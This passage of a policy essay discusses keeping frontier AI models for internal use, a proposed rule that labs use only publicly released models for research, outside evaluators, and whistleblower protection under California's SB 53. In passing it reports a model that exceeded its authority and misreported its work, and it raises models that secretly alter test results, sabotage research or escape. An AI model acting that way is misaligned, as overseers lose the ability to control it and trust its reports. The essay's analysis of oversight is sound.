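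Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. If she is right, the company's conditional promises to delay may already apply because of a model that no customer has seen. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands.

### Fewer attackers, but also fewer witnesses

Restricting a model to internal use is a good way to limit misuse. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model to attack a hospital. Among 10 million customers, there would be about 100 such people. Among 2,000 employees, the expected number is 0.02. An employee may have a more dangerous version of the model than any customer would, but the company knows who its employees are and can record what they do. This argument depends on good security, since someone who steals the weights could misuse the model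 even if it was never sold.

However, those 10 million customers would also find faults that 2,000 employees miss. Outside scientists could test the company's claims, and people who write software or defend networks could learn what such models can do and prepare for it. If the best models stay inside the company, the public will judge the state of AI by weaker ones.

Internal use also concentrates power. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that make AI less transparent and put it in fewer hands. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Anthropic published the proof, but a company could keep a valuable discovery to itself, or use a model that is far better at hacking or business strategy than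 any its competitors can buy.

According to Mills, some people want companies to keep frontier models in-house and offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. A chemist might submit a problem and receive an answer without giving instructions to the model. This would spread some of the benefits while keeping the most dangerous abilities away from attackers. The company would still decide which problems to accept and what to charge.

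Whether internal use makes sense depends on why the company is holding the model back. Careful internal use is reasonable if the model behaves well and the company fears that outsiders would misuse it. If the company can't control the model, it should keep it in isolated testing and out of its own staff's work. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model exceeded its authority and misreported what it had done. Those faults are at least as dangerous when a model works on the code that trains its successor as when it works on a customer's spreadsheet.

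### Should developers have to release what they use?

Jacob Brinton proposes allowing developers to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. In his view, the present gap between internal and public models hides progress from the public and makes the race between companies worse. He thinks the rule would be clear, would not damage the companies' revenue and would let the United States keep its lead over China, though he doesn't claim it would be enough to control the pace of development.

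The rule would remove the main advantage of secrecy, because a company could no longer use a model for months to build a better one while the public had only the previous version. Millions of people would also use a model before it could influence its successors.

Requiring a company to release a model before using it in research is meant to keep unsafe models out of research, but it would also give companies a new reason to release them. Suppose a company expects to earn $200 million from releasing a dangerous model and to pay $300 million for the harm it causes. The company would hold the model back. But if using the model in research would also save the company $150 million, the release would be worth $350 million, and the company would go ahead.

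The rule would also be hard to define. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but Fable's safeguards block some work on frontier models. Those safeguards could stop Anthropic's researchers from doing their jobs if they had to use the public version, but if they could remove them, they would no longer be using what the public has. Developers also have to run a model to train and test it, so the rule would need an exception for that. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so a rule with that exception would not have prevented it.

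Brinton's title, *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, makes a different claim from his rule and is only partly right. A model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus may be unsafe for the public but safe for a few vetted engineers, while a model that secretly alters test results is unsafe for both. A better rule would require a developer to show, before using a model for research, that it won't sabotage the research or escape. The developer would also have to disclose roughly how capable its internal models are, but not release them. Outside inspectors would have to check this, because outsiders otherwise couldn't tell which model a company's researchers were using.

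### Who can object to a model that outsiders can't see?

Customers and competitors can't point out faults in a model they have never heard of. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that some laws, including the EU's AI Act, may apply to such a model, but officials still need somebody to tell them what is happening.

Outside evaluators can do part of this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. Most regulators get far less. But the companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators who visit for a few weeks need employees to tell them where to look. Employees are also the only people there every day, though each may know only part of the problem because so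 many people are involved in the work.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how uncertain their position is. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that all three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

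Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company has to protect some information even from friendly evaluators, such as a customer's private data or a working method for stealing the weights. But even if OpenAI had a good reason for the dismissals, an engineer who is worried about a model and unsure what the rules allow will probably now tell METR less. A written list of what staff may tell an evaluator would protect the company's secrets and make them less afraid to speak.

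California law gives some protection to employees who report dangers. In March 2025 a group of experts advising the state recommended whistleblower safeguards, and Senator Scott Wiener said he was considering which of the group's recommendations to include in his bill, according to Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*. That bill became SB 53, which forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

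This protection has large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an ordinary programmer who notices an agent reading other people's files. Unless the company has broken the law, the danger must generally be catastrophic in scale, and the attack on Hugging Face was much smaller than that. Another California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the authorities or a supervisor. But current and former employees of AI companies pointed out in an open letter in June 2024 that many of the risks that worry them involve nothing illegal.

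SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, even if the company invited them in. The three OpenAI researchers probably had jobs that the law covers, but it would not clearly protect what they told METR. Legislators could close this gap by adding to the list evaluators who work under a confidentiality agreement with the developer.
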